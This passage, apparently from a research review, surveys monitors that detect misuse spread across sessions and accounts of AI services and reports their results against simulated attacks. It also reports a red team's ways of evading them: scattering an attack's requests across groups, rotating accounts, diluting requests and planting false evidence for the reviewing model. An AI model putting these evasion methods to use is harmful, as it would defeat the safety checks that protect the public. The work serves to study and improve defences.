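1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
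3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group of similar requests from all accounts. It adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. Each group keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates and in order of score. The system adds up the highest few scores.
5. If the total passes a threshold, and enough of the individual scores are high, a second model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It also does this if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself. It then allows or refuses the new request.

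Suppose the system adds up the top three scores and reviews any group with a total above 1.5, while the standard monitor refuses only requests that score above 0.9. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The standard monitor would allow all three, but their total is 1.65, so the second model reads them together. (These numbers are only for illustration. Brown and colleagues tuned the real thresholds on separate data.)

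Grouping keeps the monitor fast. If a million earlier requests fall into a thousand groups, the system makes a thousand comparisons for each new request instead of a million. The second model is slower, but it processes so few requests that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely for mentioning software vulnerabilities or security contests. For each earlier request, it receives the text, the score and a session identifier, but no payment or device details. An engineer who opens a new session for each step of a legitimate security test could therefore look like several people working together.

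### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in recordings of AI agents doing ordinary coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
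|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings and detected attacks up to 31% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, it detected about five more campaigns out of 50 than the standard monitor. The standard monitor did much better here than its 20% in the first test, so combining evidence helps less than that figure suggests.

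With a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. In Brown and colleagues' example of a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, that is about 400 harmless conversations, so most of the conversations with refusals would be harmless even if the monitor caught every harmful one. Misuse is probably much rarer on a real service, so the harmless share would be even larger. A refusal does less damage than a ban, but a company that banned accounts on this evidence alone would ban many innocent customers.

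The company can catch more campaigns if it accepts more refusals. In the larger test, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at a false positive rate of 4.30%, while the standard monitor caught as many only at a rate of 9.01%.

These results may not carry over to influence campaigns. A single part of a hacking task often looks slightly suspicious, and the monitor adds up these weak signals. A request for a short comment about tariffs could come from any customer and would probably score close to zero, so the total for several such requests would also be close to zero. A monitor for influence campaigns would need a different starting signal, such as requests to write as several different people.

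### What the red team found

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and groups, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. Most of the graph defences in the citation experiments did not undergo this kind of adaptive testing until other researchers attacked them.

The testers found two main weaknesses. First, changes in vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack across neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues fixed this by assigning each request to a set of related groups. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false positives, so the monitor now removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious requests.

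Some testers tried to mislead the second model by planting false evidence in the text it would read. The defence caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught many ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) because the testers reused similar wording under different identities. But Brown and colleagues conclude that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

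### Keeping a record for each account

A simpler approach is to combine only the conversations that belong to one account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests this on simulated users who had sent between 10 and 400 requests. The monitor keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, and a model reads them together. With a general-purpose model, Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained to detect harmful requests, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

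Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless requests can't push out earlier evidence. But when only a small share of a user's requests were harmful, every version tested still produced many more false positives.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, doesn't try to judge what a user intends. It records what the AI system has actually produced for them. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A model then reads the system's replies in each session and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The account's total record is

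V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the records of the separate sessions. A component is present in V if it appeared in any session. Suppose a phishing kit needs a login page, an email and hosting instructions. One session produces the page (1, 0, 0), the next produces nothing relevant (0, 0, 0) and a third produces the email (0, 1, 0). The total is (1, 1, 0), or two of the three components, and the detector flags the account if that passes the chosen threshold.

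Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test cases:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and F1.) Most of the improvement came from combining sessions at all, since Magnet was only slightly better than the detector that reads 20 messages. Its advantage grew when the researchers filled a user's history with copies of the same messages. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Repeating a component doesn't change Magnet's record. However, Magnet can recognise only attacks whose components an expert has already listed.

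Both designs assume that the company can tell which conversations belong to the same person. According to the 2025 benchmark paper, an attacker could weaken its defence by rotating accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts did. Brown and colleagues argue that each new account costs something to set up, may need a new payment or verification method, and can create a pattern that the company notices. Isak and Dressman tested only attackers who stay on one account. They suggest that future versions combine accounts that share a payment method, device or internet address, because it is harder to spread activity across many of these.

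Combining accounts would create new risks for Magnet, such as false suspicion of legitimate users. For example, three colleagues might pay with the same company card, while one designs login pages, another writes emails to customers and the third sets up servers. Their merged records would contain every component of a phishing kit. Magnet never removes a component, so the suspicion would be permanent unless someone reviewed it.

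### Linking accounts by what they ask for

If an operator has kept the accounts' payment and network records separate, the requests may be the only evidence left to link them. Looking for similar text isn't always enough, because requests with the same purpose can be about different topics. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

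Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find past requests that serve the same purpose as a new one, then gave all of these requests to a classifier. The small model found related requests better than much larger models built to measure general similarity. But the method requires the company to store users' histories, and it works less well if a person spreads their requests across several accounts.

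Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, come closest to building a graph. They give every pair of sessions a score for how likely it is that the same attacker is behind both:

score = 0.6 × similarity in the use of tools + 0.4 × similarity in writing style

Tools here are actions such as searching the web or running code. Park and colleagues also measured timing, but gave it a weight of zero because it did not improve the results. Their method had an AUC of 0.82, while methods that judged each session separately did little better than chance. The signal also persisted under several fixed disguises, but they did not test an attacker who could see the scores and respond to them.

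An AUC of 0.82 is not enough to link accounts automatically. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, so a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs would create about 5,000 false links. The score is more useful for deciding which sessions an investigator should compare.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether requests alone can reveal a group of accounts copying a model through distillation. Khilar used real ChatGPT conversations, treated each IP address as an account, and replaced real accounts with 50 invented ones in each test week. The detectors looked for accounts whose requests shifted towards the same topics, and compared the most closely related group with groups from earlier weeks.

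Khilar fixed the design and then ran it once on 17 new weeks. The main results for three related detectors were:

| Activity added to the week | Share of weeks in which the detectors raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Copying with questions from a maths dataset | 86–100% |
| The same, diluted with ordinary requests | 50–96% for the best detector, none for the others |
| Copying with real users' requests, chosen to include more maths | At most 4% |
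| A harmless customer testing the model from ten accounts | 87–100% |

The detectors raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without any added activity. The result in the last row of the table is a more serious problem, because it shows that the detectors respond to coordination rather than misuse. The customer really is coordinating, just like the fans who agree to post a hashtag together.

Khilar also gives a formula for the best result that any monitor of this kind could achieve. If a harmless group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, then

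highest possible detection rate = allowed false alarm rate ÷ share of weeks in which such a group appears

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. To catch it more often, the company would need another kind of evidence, such as who pays for the accounts, rather than a better algorithm.

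The size of the service also matters, because the invented accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test, but 50 accounts would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 customers. In separate tests, Khilar found no usable detector when the coordinating accounts were 2.5% of the total or less. A campaign that grew gradually also distorted the detectors' baseline for normal traffic, and cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping unchanged copies of older data for comparison, but has not yet tested a full defence.

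The method was much more effective when the company already knew some of the accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. The test assumed ideal thresholds and a known campaign size, so a real investigation would probably do worse. Still, the result suggests a few accounts linked by payment records could lead an investigator to many others.

A company can also create evidence by slowing a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and it took twelve weeks.

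### How similar these links are to friendships

AI monitors differ from detection systems on social networks in what counts as a link, who controls it, what an attacker can see and how far a mistake can spread. These differences weaken the argument from social networks to AI monitors, which assumes that both work in the same way.

The attacker in the 2019 experiments changed entries in a stored table of links, which the stateful monitor doesn't have. Its nearest equivalent to a link is two requests belonging to the same group, which depends on their text. Park and colleagues' pair scores are more like weighted links. Magnet links all sessions from the same account, so sessions from a second account are not linked to those from the first.

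An AI customer can send requests that resemble other people's without anyone's consent, whereas a fake Facebook account needs real users to agree to be its friends. In this respect, links inferred from similar requests are easier to change than friendships. But changing a request also changes what the model returns and may make the answer less useful, while a friendship doesn't affect what an account can post.

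Khilar measured how much campaigns lose by evading detection by training a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that evaded every detector gave the small model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. This result comes from one small model and one maths test. An influence operator might lose much less, since requests for political comments already resemble ordinary requests.

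**What the attacker can observe.** Many social networks show users' friends or followers, and Wang and Gong's attacker did almost as well knowing a fifth of the network as knowing all of it. An AI company's customers, by contrast, can't look up each other's requests or see how a monitor has grouped them. Public collections of conversations, like the one Khilar used, give only a rough idea of normal traffic.

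A monitor that immediately refuses requests gives the attacker feedback, though it is ambiguous because the refusal may instead come from the model's own training or from a standard monitor. A company could reveal less by acting later, but it would then let some harmful requests through.

In collective classification, a false link can spread trust as well as suspicion, since links to trusted accounts lower a fake account's score. The stateful monitor has no negative scores and adds up only the highest ones. In the earlier example, adding a thousand harmless requests to the group would leave the total at 1.65. This blocks the main method used in the 2019 attack, although an attacker can still try to keep suspicious requests from being grouped together.

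Grouping requests can spread suspicion, but not as far as merging accounts in Magnet would. If an honest request lands in a suspicious group, the second model judges it alongside the other requests and may wrongly refuse it. The group stores the standard monitor's original score, not the second model's verdict, so the mistake doesn't raise the scores of later requests.

Khilar's method, which starts from known accounts, is the most similar to collective classification. If one of those accounts actually belongs to an innocent customer, the search could also pick up other innocent customers with similar interests.

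### A test that is still missing

Existing benchmarks don't measure how well a cross-account monitor would detect an influence campaign. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides about 6,200 transcripts for testing monitors, but each contains a single conversation. On tasks split within a conversation, the best monitors reached an AUC of 0.95, but all of them were poor at identifying when the harm began. In an influence campaign, a late alarm may come after the posts are public.

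Other studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Study | Activity tested | Links between accounts | Does the opponent adapt? | Does it measure detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Hacking through many AI accounts | Similar requests | Yes, human testers did | Yes |
| Isak and Dressman | Harmful tasks through one AI account | The account itself | No | Yes |
| Khilar | Copying a model through many AI accounts | Similar requests | Only in ways the researcher designed | Yes |
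| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Influence campaigns on Telegram | Similar posts, links and timing | No | Yes |
| Olejnik and colleagues | Influence campaigns on a simulated platform | Follows | Yes, to events on the platform | No |

The last two studies could supply much of what a better test needs. The campaigns that Antonakaki and Ioannidis created have known members, but Telegram channels spread posts by forwarding and have no network of mutual follows. Olejnik and colleagues simulate a network of follows, in which a hidden manager reads summaries of recent activity and gives the campaign's accounts new instructions. However, their simulation has no monitor for detecting those accounts.

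A suitable test would connect an operator's AI accounts to the social media accounts that publish their output, and give the social media accounts realistic links to real users. The operator would respond to refusals and bans over several months. The harmless traffic would need to include groups that are easy to mistake for a campaign, such as election offices, public relations agencies and students with the same assignment. The researchers would report how many campaign accounts the monitor missed, how many innocent customers it flagged and how much of its audience the campaign kept.

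AI companies are in the best position to run such a test because they have records of how their customers normally behave. Khilar makes a similar point and lists measuring ordinary coordination in a real company's logs as the top priority for future work.
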